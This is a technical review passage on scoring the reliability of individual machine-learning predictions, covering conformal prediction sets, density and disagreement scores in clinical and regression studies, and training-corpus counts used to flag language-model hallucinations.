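The set contains a single class partly because of the score they chose, too. The classifier's probabilities are near-certain far from the data, so any conformal rule based on them will treat the predicted class as a safe choice there. A score that increases with distance from the training cases could give a different set. The test uses one chosen query on one artificial data set, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. It is still a fair warning to users who take a small prediction set as a sign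 that the training data support the prediction.

Shahbazi and Asudeh also criticise the empty sets that appeared near the class boundaries at the 80% target. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, giving its predicted class for every query already produces 95% coverage, so the rule can get down to 80% only by giving some queries no class at all. An empty set is confusing, but here it does mark the doubtful cases. Raising the target removed the empty sets and produced sets with several classes in the same areas.

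### When a class has 97% coverage and most of its labels are wrong

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a guarantee can hold and still mislead a reader. The study used the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 belonged to an "atypical" group with related or other neurological conditions, and 410 were healthy. The typical record lacked about three quarters of the possible entries.

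The researchers calibrated each diagnosis separately, with targets of 90% for Parkinson's disease, 95% for the atypical group and 90% for healthy people. The score for a diagnosis is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the limit for that diagnosis. In their illustration, a person has probabilities of 0.60 for Parkinson's disease, 0.30 for atypical and 0.10 for healthy, so the scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. With limits of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75, the set contains the first two diagnoses.

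The table shows how often the output of several rules included the recorded diagnosis. One rule reports only the most probable diagnosis, and another forms conformal sets from the same probabilities. Two more use 21 analyses with different models and assumptions about the missing entries. One of these combines the scores before calibration, and the other includes every diagnosis that appears in any of the 21 sets.

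| Rule | All records | Parkinson's | Atypical | Healthy | Average number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 89.3% | 98.6% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 1.00 |
| Conformal sets | 93.4% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 1.85 |
| Combined scores | 90.1% | 89.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 1.81 |
| Union of 21 sets | about 99% | 98.7% | 100% | not published | 2.29 |

In the first row, a good average also hides poor results for one group. The model is right 89.3% of the time, but always answering "Parkinson's disease" would be right 83.1% of the time, and the model correctly diagnoses only about one in ten of the atypical records. Conformal sets include the correct diagnosis for nearly all the atypical records by listing more than one diagnosis.

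Each split set aside about a fifth of the participants for calibration, including only about 34 people from the atypical group. For a 95% target, the rule selects the largest of the 34 scores, so the least typical of these people determines the limit for everyone. This probably explains why coverage was above the target.

#### What a single diagnosis means

With combined scores, 298 outputs contained only the atypical group, and 180 of them (60%) were wrong. Yet the same rule included the atypical diagnosis in the output for 96.7% of the records of people who had it, above the 95% target.

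The two figures have different denominators. Coverage is the share of people with the condition whose sets include it. A doctor who sees the output "atypical" needs to know how many people with that output have the condition. The evaluation contained 513 atypical records and 9,789 others. The rule named the atypical group alone for 118 of the atypical records (23%) and 180 of the others (1.8%). The wrong outputs outnumbered the correct ones because the second group was so much larger.

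For comparison, 24 of the 445 outputs that named "healthy" alone were wrong (about 5%). A set with one diagnosis is therefore not equally reliable in every case, even within one study and under one rule. The measured error rate for the particular output is a better guide.

The study's design limits what the 60% can show. Bi and colleagues tested every participant in each of three rounds of cross-validation and pooled the results, so the 298 outputs may come from considerably fewer people. The atypical group has only 171 members and includes conditions as different as dementia with Lewy bodies and essential tremor. The researchers also developed these rules on the same cohort. The exact percentage could easily be different at another hospital, but the same problem would remain, because imperfect predictions of a rare class often include many false positives.

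#### Averages within a class

When sets are calibrated separately for each diagnosis, their coverage is still only an average over the records with that diagnosis. A further rule, which enlarged some sets to avoid serious mistakes, included the correct diagnosis for 90.7% of healthy records overall, but for only 81.0% of those in the quarter with the most missing information (quarters were defined on the development data). The union of 21 sets included the correct diagnosis for every healthy record in this quarter, but it listed all three diagnoses for 96.5% of all records there, which tells a doctor almost nothing.

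Bi and colleagues also tried to predict which single-diagnosis outputs were wrong. They built a reliability score from six signals, including missing information, disagreement between models and the spread of the predicted probabilities. The score was slightly worse at ranking errors than a simple measure of the model's confidence. This was an imperfect test of the six signals, because the researchers trained the score on errors in the most probable diagnosis, which differed from the diagnosis in the set for 8% of these outputs. Among the outputs that named only the atypical group, where a warning would have been most useful, the score had limited ability to distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones.

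## How well the scores find actual errors

Researchers who propose a reliability score usually test it themselves, and they choose the data sets and the other scores they compare it with. To find out which kind of score works best, someone has to run several kinds on the same predictions. Few people have done this, and the existing comparisons vary a lot in quality.

### What a fair test needs

A comparison of scoring methods should report both the error rate in each score bin and a measure of ranking such as AUROC. Binned error rates show what a score means, for example that 8% of the predictions scoring above 0.9 were wrong. But a method can look poor in bins just because its scores bunch together at one end of the scale, and it can rank predictions poorly even when its error rates rise steadily from bin to bin. AUROC has neither problem, but it doesn't show what a score of 0.9 means.

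The test set also needs enough errors. If it contains only 20, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.065 between samples, so an AUROC of 0.6 could easily be luck. With 500 errors, the standard deviation is about 0.013. When a score is good, the most reliable bin is the hardest to measure because it contains very few errors.

The share of errors a density test catches also depends on how many test cases are remote. Suppose a model is wrong about half of the remote cases and 10% of the others. If 1% of the test cases are remote, a density test that flags exactly those cases catches 5% of the errors. If the researchers add outliers until 30% of the cases are remote, the same test catches 68%. A bank or hospital would see a result closer to 5%.

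Researchers should fix the settings before looking at the test errors. Otherwise, a method with three adjustable settings can outperform others just because they tried more combinations of its settings. They should also compare each method with a random ranking, which shows how well chance alone would do, and with the model's own confidence, which shows whether the extra work is worthwhile. The trust score, for instance, beat confidence in only three of the nine comparisons on tabular data by Xiong and colleagues.

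### The area under the risk–coverage curve

Another way to judge a ranking is the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate or average loss among accepted predictions ("risk") against the share of predictions accepted ("coverage"). The area under the curve is the average risk across all acceptance rates, so lower is better.

In the earlier example, two of the ten predictions are wrong, and they rank least and third-least reliable. The error rate is 0 if the user accepts up to seven predictions, 1/8 for eight, 1/9 for nine and 2/10 for all ten. The area is the average of these ten rates, (0.125 + 0.111 + 0.2)/10 = 0.044. A perfect ranking would give 0.031, and a random one 0.2 on average. Rhodes and colleagues and Detavernier and De Bock reported averaged accuracies, which equal one minus this area.

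One well-known flaw of the area is that it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking. If five of the ten predictions are wrong and the score ranks them perfectly, the area is 0.177, barely better than for a random ranking of the predictions from the model with two errors. Subtracting the area of a perfect ranking helps, and leaves 0.0125 in the original example, but the result still depends on the number of errors.

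The area also gives heavy weight to errors among the predictions ranked most reliable. If one prediction in 100 is wrong, it adds 0.0001 to the area when ranked least reliable, 0.007 when ranked in the middle and 0.052 when ranked most reliable. Moving the error from the middle to the top raises the area more than six times as much as moving it from the bottom to the middle, while AUROC treats the two moves about equally. Giving confident errors more weight can be justified, but one mislabelled test case could then determine which of two scores looks better. Dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, instead of the number of accepted cases, changes the three figures to 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.01.

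Finally, the area is an average that includes acceptance rates nobody would use. A hospital that plans to set aside a fifth of its predictions learns more from the error rate at 80% acceptance than from an average that includes the error rate at 5%.

### Five methods on the same patients

Correia and colleagues compared five methods on 4,412 records from an Indonesian hospital. A logistic regression used blood tests, age and sex to predict whether a patient would be treated inside or outside the hospital. They repeated the whole process on ten random splits, each with 442 test cases.

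Two of the methods group the training cases into clusters and score a query by the size of its cluster, or zero if it belongs to none. One uses subtractive clustering, which builds clusters around the densest points, and the other uses DBSCAN, which joins neighbouring dense points. The distance method counts the training cases of the predicted class within a fixed distance of the query. The interpretable confidence measure (ICM) takes the query's nearest neighbours and compares how close the supporting and opposing ones are to it.

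The fifth method, adapted from work by Henriques and colleagues, combines density with local fit by multiplying three numbers. The first is the number of training cases within the fixed distance of the query, divided by nine and capped at 1. The second is the share of those cases whose true label matches the model's prediction for the query. The third is the share that the model puts in the same class as the query. If a query has six such neighbours, the true labels of five match the prediction, and the model puts all six in the predicted class, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.56.

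Correia and colleagues chose the fixed distance from the training inputs alone, without tuning it on errors. They picked a value within which a training case has about nine others. Men and women can probably never be neighbours under this limit. Sex is coded as 0 or 1, so if the distance includes sex, a man and a woman are at least 1 unit apart, which is more than the limit of 0.107.

The study reports error rates in ten intervals for each predicted class, but no measure of how well the scores rank predictions. The table below combines the two classes and adds an AUROC estimated from the published averages, treating all predictions in the same interval as tied. The model was wrong about 29% of the time overall.

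| Method | Predictions scoring 0.1 or less | Error rate among them | Predictions scoring above 0.9 (of 442) | Error rate among them | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 92% | 29% | 26 | 23% | 0.51 |
| DBSCAN | 69% | 29% | 64 | 26% | 0.51 |
| Distance | 20% | 39% | 134 | 20% | 0.61 |
| ICM | 60% | 37% | 0 | – | 0.63 |
| Density and local fit | 24% | 43% | 26 | 8% | 0.64 |

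The clustering methods were hardly better than chance. They left most patients outside every cluster, and the clusters that DBSCAN did find generally contained both classes. The distance method did better, but it gave its top scores to nearly a third of the predictions, and a fifth of those were wrong. It counts supporting cases and ignores opposing ones, so a prediction in a crowded area with mixed labels can receive a high score.

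The combined method had the cleanest bins, and Correia and colleagues judged it the best of the five. They thought the ICM was too restrictive because it gave almost no prediction a score above 0.5. But its estimated AUROC is nearly the same as the combined method's, so the main problem seems to be its scale. The ICM averages the weights of supporting and opposing neighbours separately, so eight supporters and one opponent at the same distance cancel out, which would explain many of the low scores. When Correia and colleagues changed the formula to divide the difference between the two averages by their sum, the scores spread over the whole range.

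An AUROC of 0.64 is modest. Accepting only the predictions that the combined method scored above 0.5 would keep 40% of them and reduce the error rate from 29% to 18%. The 8% error rate for the top interval comes from about two errors in 26 cases per split. One such split is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 24%, and the ten splits are not independent tests because they reuse the same patients.

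The comparison with the model's own confidence is also limited. On the one split that Correia and colleagues show, predictions in the model's top confidence interval still had error rates of roughly 20% and 33% for the two classes. This favours the combined method, but few predictions fell in that interval. Ranking all the predictions by confidence would have been a better baseline.

### Distance against disagreement

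In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared eleven scores for models that predict quantities, using five public data sets. Their interest came from vaccine manufacturing, where a model predicts a batch's yield from sensor readings, and a change in raw materials can make the batch unlike those in the training data.

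Some of their scores use only the inputs, such as leverage and the distance to the fifth-nearest training case. Others use a model's uncertainty, such as the spread of predictions in an ensemble trained on resampled data. To compare the scores, the researchers used each one to accept predictions from most to least reliable until the average error of the accepted ones exceeded a strict limit. With a better score, they could accept a larger share of the predictions before exceeding it. The table shows the acceptance rates for five of the scores, averaged over several kinds of prediction model.

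| Score | California houses | Boston houses | Building energy | Abalone age | Wine quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 48% | 68% | 75% | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| Leverage | 68% | 60% | 27% | 58% | 27% | 48% |
| Fifth-neighbour distance | 36% | 72% | 30% | 54% | 40% | 46% |
| Bayesian neural network | 66% | 41% | 55% | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| Gaussian process | 9% | 70% | 10% | 64% | 28% | 36% |

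Ensemble spread had a clear lead on average and was the best score on three of the five data sets. A plausible reason is that the ensemble consists of the same kind of model that makes the predictions, so its members tend to disagree where that model is unstable, whereas the Bayesian neural network and the Gaussian process each supplied uncertainty for a different model's predictions. Leverage was the best score on the Californian houses but one of the worst on building energy, so a test on a single data set could have made it look good or bad.

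Khurshid and colleagues point out that the ranking of the scores can change with the error limit. They also arranged the errors by score, smoothed them into a curve, and measured how far the curve departs from the average error. Ensemble spread came first again, while leverage dropped from second place to joint sixth. This measure is seriously flawed because it adds up absolute differences, so a score that ranks every prediction backwards gets the same credit as one that ranks them correctly.

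The study's highest acceptance rate, 68%, comes from using the Bayesian neural network both to make the predictions and to score them, which Khurshid and colleagues recommend. But the 68% and the 62% for ensemble spread are for different predictions, and they acknowledge that a more accurate model tends to get a higher acceptance rate at a similar limit. The result therefore doesn't show whether the higher rate comes from a better score or a better model.

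Researchers have long known that how well a score finds errors depends on the data and the model, which is why Bosnić and Kononenko proposed in 2010 to choose the score separately for each data set and model.

### Fewer errors or easier targets

When the outcome is a quantity, a score can reduce the average error without providing any information about the model. For example, if a model always predicts that a drug will have no effect, its error is the size of the drug's effect. Any score that picks out weak drugs will then reduce the average error among the accepted predictions, even though the model has learned nothing.

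Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, studied a situation close to this one. They worked with siRNAs, short double-stranded pieces of RNA that switch off a chosen gene. Chemists modify siRNAs to make them more stable or effective. The researchers used a neural network to predict the difference in activity within each of 156 pairs of molecules that differ in their chemical modifications. They then asked which scores could identify the pairs with reliable predictions.

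Chemical novelty is a density test that measures how far a pair is from the training molecules. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among three networks trained from different random starting points. The researchers also devised a stability score called probe sensitivity. Some of the network's parameters apply only to types of chemical link that never occur in the training molecules, so changing them cannot affect any prediction for those molecules. The probe changes these parameters by up to a quarter of their typical size and records how far the prediction for the query moves. If it moves a lot, the prediction depends on parameters that the training data did not determine.

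Khodagholi and Yousefi chose an acceptance rate of 60% for the main comparison. For each score, they also calculated the error from predicting no difference for the pairs that score accepted.

| Score | Mean squared error of the network | Error from predicting no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.452 | 0.451 |
| Chemical novelty | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.364 | 0.363 |
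| Probe sensitivity | 0.357 | 0.356 |

The last column shows that the network did slightly worse than predicting no difference in every row. Disagreement and the probe had mostly selected pairs whose activity really was similar. The first column of numbers alone would make disagreement and the probe appear to work well and novelty appear to help a little.

The novelty score did not help find errors. A density test can't rank queries that are all equally unfamiliar, and by this measure all 156 pairs were equally far from the training data. The researchers handled ties by keeping 60% of the weight of every tied pair, so 0.435 is just the error on the whole set.

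The same effect is even larger at lower acceptance rates. Keeping the 20% of pairs with the lowest probe sensitivity reduced the network's error from 0.435 to 0.149, but predicting no difference for those pairs gave an error of 0.150. The network's error was therefore only 1% lower, and at an acceptance rate of 40% it was less than 0.1% lower. After subtracting the error from predicting no difference, the probe had a small advantage over disagreement at 20% and 40% that was probably not due to chance. At 60%, the data could not confirm an advantage. Even the positive results are fragile, because the 156 pairs form only 12 groups of related sequences from one family of patents.

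The probe can also fail to flag poor predictions. Khodagholi and Yousefi built another version of the network in which the untrained parameters don't affect any prediction. This removed one source of instability and made probe sensitivity zero for every prediction, but the network still predicted a separate set of 140 chemical interactions poorly.

A score that finds predictions accurate to within a required amount can be useful whatever the reason their errors are small. But if predicting a constant works equally well on the same cases, the user has no reason to use the model. Reporting the constant's error on the accepted cases, as Khodagholi and Yousefi did, takes little work and shows whether this has happened.

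### Predicting which benchmark scores to trust

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gives a more encouraging result and compares data-centric evidence directly with disagreement. The study fills in missing results in a table of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, where only 23% of the entries are known. The median error is about 4.6 points.

The researchers trained small models to estimate the error of each prediction from different kinds of evidence. One used disagreement among alternative prediction methods. Another used measures of how much relevant data the table contains, such as how many results are known for the AI model and the benchmark, and how closely each correlates with its nearest counterpart. A hybrid used both. They tested each one on held-out entries, without giving it the true result for the entry whose error it was estimating.

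The hybrid gave the best ranking. Its median error was 3.10 points for the most trusted 60% of predictions, 2.51 for the most trusted 40% and 1.83 for the most trusted 20%. At 20%, it did better than either kind of evidence alone.

The hybrid's advantage over disagreement is much smaller when the estimates are used to build intervals. To contain the true result 90% of the time, the intervals had to be 27.0 points wide with the hybrid, 27.4 with disagreement alone and 29.2 with table support alone. At 80%, the hybrid's intervals were slightly wider than those from disagreement. An interval of 27 points is a poor guide to an AI model's score, even if the median error is at most 5 points.

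Part of the improvement here, too, may come from favouring benchmarks on which all AI models get similar results, since these are easier to predict. The hybrid's inputs include how widely results vary on each benchmark, so it could reduce the median error this way. Comparing the errors of the accepted predictions with those from simply guessing each benchmark's median result would show how much of the improvement is not explained by this.

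Other experiments in the study do support the idea behind density tests. The researchers hid most of the known results for 23 benchmarks, then revealed them gradually. With 5 known results per benchmark, the median error was 5.8 points and the 80% intervals were 32 points wide. With 20, the error fell to 4.7 points and the width to 23. Removing closely correlated benchmarks from the table also made predictions worse, while removing benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. The relevant neighbours were therefore benchmarks with similar patterns of results, which a person choosing by topic would have missed.

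### Whether any measure is best

Comparisons on images have mostly used scores taken from the model itself. *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks* (Wongso et al., 2025) compares three measures of how much an input reveals about its class. The most successful, pointwise V-information, is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a class after seeing the input, minus the logarithm of the probability it would give without the input. The gain is 3 bits if a class goes from 10% to 80% but only 1 bit if it goes from 40% to 80%, although the model's final confidence is the same.

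Wongso and colleagues found that this measure matched or beat existing methods at both error detection and calibration. When all classes are equally common, though, the subtracted term is the same for every prediction and cannot change the ranking, so any improvement must come from better probability estimates. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether looking at nearby training images would help.

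Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no measure is best for every purpose. To decide which predictions to accept, they recommend a measure built from the same loss the user wants to keep low. They found that mutual information, which measures how much the plausible models disagree, worked best for detecting inputs from a different population. A measure based on the share of wrong classes did better for choosing which new cases to label.

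A reliability score should match the user's loss, because the loss can change which predictions rank as least reliable. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong when it calls one patient healthy, and a 20% chance of being wrong when it calls another patient ill. If all errors are equally bad, the second prediction is less reliable. But if a missed illness has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.0 for the first prediction and 0.2 for the second, so the first is less reliable.

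The evidence on single predictions fits this argument, but it also shows that the best score for a given purpose changes with the data and the model. Leverage, for example, performed differently on Californian houses than on building energy, and Detavernier and De Bock's robustness measures did not consistently outperform uncertainty measures. A developer who has matched a score to its purpose therefore still has to test it on the model and data in question.

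The choice of score still matters. For the hospital's patients, the two clustering methods were close to useless, while simple counts of nearby cases carried some information. Ensemble disagreement is a sensible first choice for finding errors among ordinary queries when there is enough compute to train several models, and neighbours' labels are an option that needs less. A density test can show when a query is unlike the training data. A bank may want to know that its records contain hardly any applicants like the current one, even if such applicants are so rare that flagging them would prevent only a few of its errors.

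## Language models: checking one answer against the training text

A language model is trained on text, mostly web pages, that can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It outputs sentences that may draw on many documents or match none, so what counts as a similar training case is less obvious. Suppose a user asks where the poet Dante was born and the model answers "Florence". Someone could count the documents that mention Dante, those that mention Florence, or those that mention both. All three counts are density tests of a kind, but only the last concerns the claim itself.

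### Counting phrases in trillions of words

Scanning the whole corpus for every question would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
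6. the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "the", a program uses binary search to find the first and last entries that begin with it, here 5 and 6. Searching a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list. Building it for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one large computer. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

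These counts include only exact matches. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break makes a sentence a different sequence, so the count is a minimum for how often the sentence appeared in training. A 140-word paragraph typically has a count of zero. A failed search also returns nothing, so a program has to check that the index is working before treating a zero as evidence.

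### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use such an index to link a whole answer to its training text. Their system works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
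2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, which tend to be long and distinctive. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

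In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. A language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a document and see which website it came from. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. OLMoTrace gives no reliability score, so the user has to read the documents and judge the answer's reliability.

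### Accuracy on frequent and rare facts

The idea that counts of relevant training documents could indicate an answer's reliability comes largely from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of many trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the main subject of the question and the correct answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

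People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which both models answered poorly.

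Across all questions, the number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy. But these counts were unrelated to accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

Newer work shows the same pattern. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Shah and Kathrotia write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that larger models perform better on average but still fail persistently on rare knowledge.

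Kandpal and colleagues counted documents containing the correct answer. A user does not know the correct answer and can only count documents containing the model's answer, which is a weaker test. If a model wrongly gives Ravenna as Dante's birthplace, many documents must still mention both Dante and Ravenna, because he died there.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a theoretical reason for errors on rare facts. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Suppose a fifth of the training examples about birthdays concern people who appear in no other such example. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of new examples would then concern people missing from the training data. A model that answers questions about these people has to guess, and will almost always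 be wrong.

Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is greater than 1 and the bound is useless.

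This bound applies to an error rate over many questions. The singleton rate s is computed over the whole set of facts, so it is the same for every query and cannot rank one answer below another. The theorem also does not imply that the model is wrong about facts that appear once in the training text. A model could answer correctly on all of those and make all its errors on people who never appear there. Flagging answers whose facts appear exactly once would then flag only correct answers.

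The bound also doesn't mean that every language model must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", although it is then no longer calibrated in their sense.

### Detecting wrong answers from word counts

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether counts can identify wrong answers when the right ones are unknown. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus, leaving out the books for copyright reasons. The models answered factual questions from memory in two tasks, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and questions about a supplied passage in a third, CoQA. The main criterion treated an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer, and a more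 lenient one accepted partial overlap.

The researchers averaged the counts of all sequences of one to five tokens in each question. They did the same for sequences of one or two tokens in the answer, and counted occurrences of the full answer. They also counted key phrases that another language model, GPT-4o, had picked out from the question.

An average of raw counts depends mostly on the most common sequences. For example, the question of which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto contains "Manifesto", which appears 1.6 million times in the corpus, and "for the Communist", which appears about 56,000 times. The count for "Manifesto" therefore largely determines the average. To address this, the researchers also tried a second score, which measures how predictable the wording is. It divides the count of each sequence by the count of the same sequence without its last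 token, then averages the logarithms of these ratios.

#### Question frequency and answer frequency

When the models answered from memory, they were somewhat more likely to answer correctly if the question's wording was more frequent, with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, the frequency of the wording had no measurable relation to correctness, presumably because the passage supplies the information.

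Answer frequency showed a different pattern. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or stock phrases. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to name real people or things, and among these, the more frequent ones were more likely to be right. A single frequency cut-off would therefore work poorly.

On CoQA, answers whose full phrase appeared often in the corpus were much more likely to be right under exact matching, but the relation was weaker under the lenient criterion. This may be because short answers are more common in the corpus and easier to match exactly.

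#### With and without the model's own probabilities

The average log-probability the model gave its answer's tokens was a better score than any count. The researchers then combined log-probability with the counts. The table shows the accuracy of a cut-off on the answer's probability and of small decision trees with and without raw counts, for the 7-billion-parameter model under exact matching. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score about 0.5.

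| Task | Cut-off on answer probability | Tree, answer probability only | Tree, counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are one or two percentage points. They may not come entirely from the counts, because the larger set of inputs also includes the probability the model assigned to the question.

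The larger model's gain on NQ-Open is large but fragile. Under the lenient criterion, adding counts raised the tree's accuracy from 0.501 to 0.610 with this model but lowered it from 0.602 to 0.551 with the smaller one. Accuracies also varied widely between random splits, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.13. Part of the improvement came from outputs in which the model only repeated the marker that introduces a question in the prompt. The counts isolated these outputs well, but a one-line rule would also isolate them.

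Zhang and colleagues conclude that counts are weak on their own but can complement the model's probabilities. That seems fair for these models, though there is little evidence that the benefit is large.

### Using counts to decide when to look something up

A developer can also have the system search for more information when a count is low. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two checks. Before the model answers, a program counts how often the names in the question appear in the training corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and adds the results to the prompt. After each sentence of the answer, a small language model extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects. If the two names in any pair never appear together within a span of 1,000 tokens in the corpus, the program searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

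In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare, so the first check triggered a search, and the model then named the right director, Xawery Żuławski. It then invented a mother, Anna Żuławski. The two names never appeared together in the corpus, so the second check triggered another search, which led to the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

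On a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered 20.1% correctly without searching and 32.7% with both checks. The best competing method, which uses the model's internal states to decide when to search, reached 25.3%. Removing only the check on pairs lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 27.6%, and removing only the check on the question lowered it to 30.2%.

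Part of the advantage may come from better searches. In the film example, two competing methods searched for a director the model had invented, whereas Min and colleagues' method searches for the subject and the relation, such as "Xawery Żuławski mother". The check on the question is also not very selective, since it triggers a search about three quarters of the time. Name frequency is a weak guide to reliability here. Without searching, the model correctly answered 12.8% of questions whose names never appeared in the corpus and only 25.9% of those whose names averaged more than 5,000 appearances.

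Min and colleagues also examined false sentences from wrong answers on two benchmarks. The pair check caught about half of them (95 of 183 on one benchmark and 95 of 202 on the other). In most of the missed cases, the two names appeared together but in a different relation, as with Dante and Ravenna. Searching for the whole phrase, including the relation, raised detection to 81% and 77% but required 39–51% more searches.

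The sample contained only wrong answers, so these detection rates don't measure how often the checks flag true sentences. An unnecessary search takes little time, but if the program refused to answer whenever a pair was missing, each false alarm would deprive the user of a correct answer. Min and colleagues suggest using counts to decide when to refuse but do not test this.

### A popular myth, a paraphrase and a new proof

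Many web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. If a model repeats it too, every count of matches in the training text will make the answer look reliable, and even pages that debunk the myth will add to the total. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training data, although later training reduces some common misconceptions.

High frequency in the training text can even cause an error. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose the more popular option in multiple-choice questions, although the correct one is often less popular. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which a frequent association overrides the one that the prompt supports. Someone therefore has to read the matching documents to check whether they support the claim, and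 OLMoTrace can help.

A correct paraphrase may not appear in the training text. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token ones, appeared nowhere in the corpus. Many were ordinary phrases, so a phrase's absence from the corpus is a poor reason to doubt an answer.

The same thing happens with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a match, and for longer passages OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method did.

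Counting names instead of phrases avoids some of these failures, but a count of "New York City" still misses "NYC". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of one model, Pythia-12B, was more closely related to how often the corpus mentions a person or thing under any name than to how often it uses the name in the question. A count should therefore include every known name. Embeddings could also match paraphrases, though they can hide differences that matter.

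A model can reason its way to a correct answer that no document contains. For example, it might settle a decades-old mathematical problem by constructing a counterexample, and a proof checker might accept a formal version of the argument.

Older training text would contain the names of the problem and its concepts, often together, and statements that the problem was unsolved. A check on pairs of names would probably flag nothing, and a search for the new argument would find no matches. Both checks would give the same results for a flawed proof of the opposite answer, so the evidence that the proof is correct comes from the proof checker, which tests each step.

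Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The corpus probably contains few of the 8.1 billion possible products of two five-digit numbers, but a calculator can check any of them. A low count in the training text is therefore a better reason to doubt a birthday than a calculation.

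### When the training data are secret

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Outsiders can use an open corpus as a substitute, because large collections of web text have much in common. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five corpora, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus in this way for models with undisclosed training data. On the benchmark of questions that require several facts, GPT-5-chat's accuracy was 50.1% without searching, 51.0% when it searched once before every answer, and 59.7% with this method. They could not compare the method with those that need access to a model's internal states.

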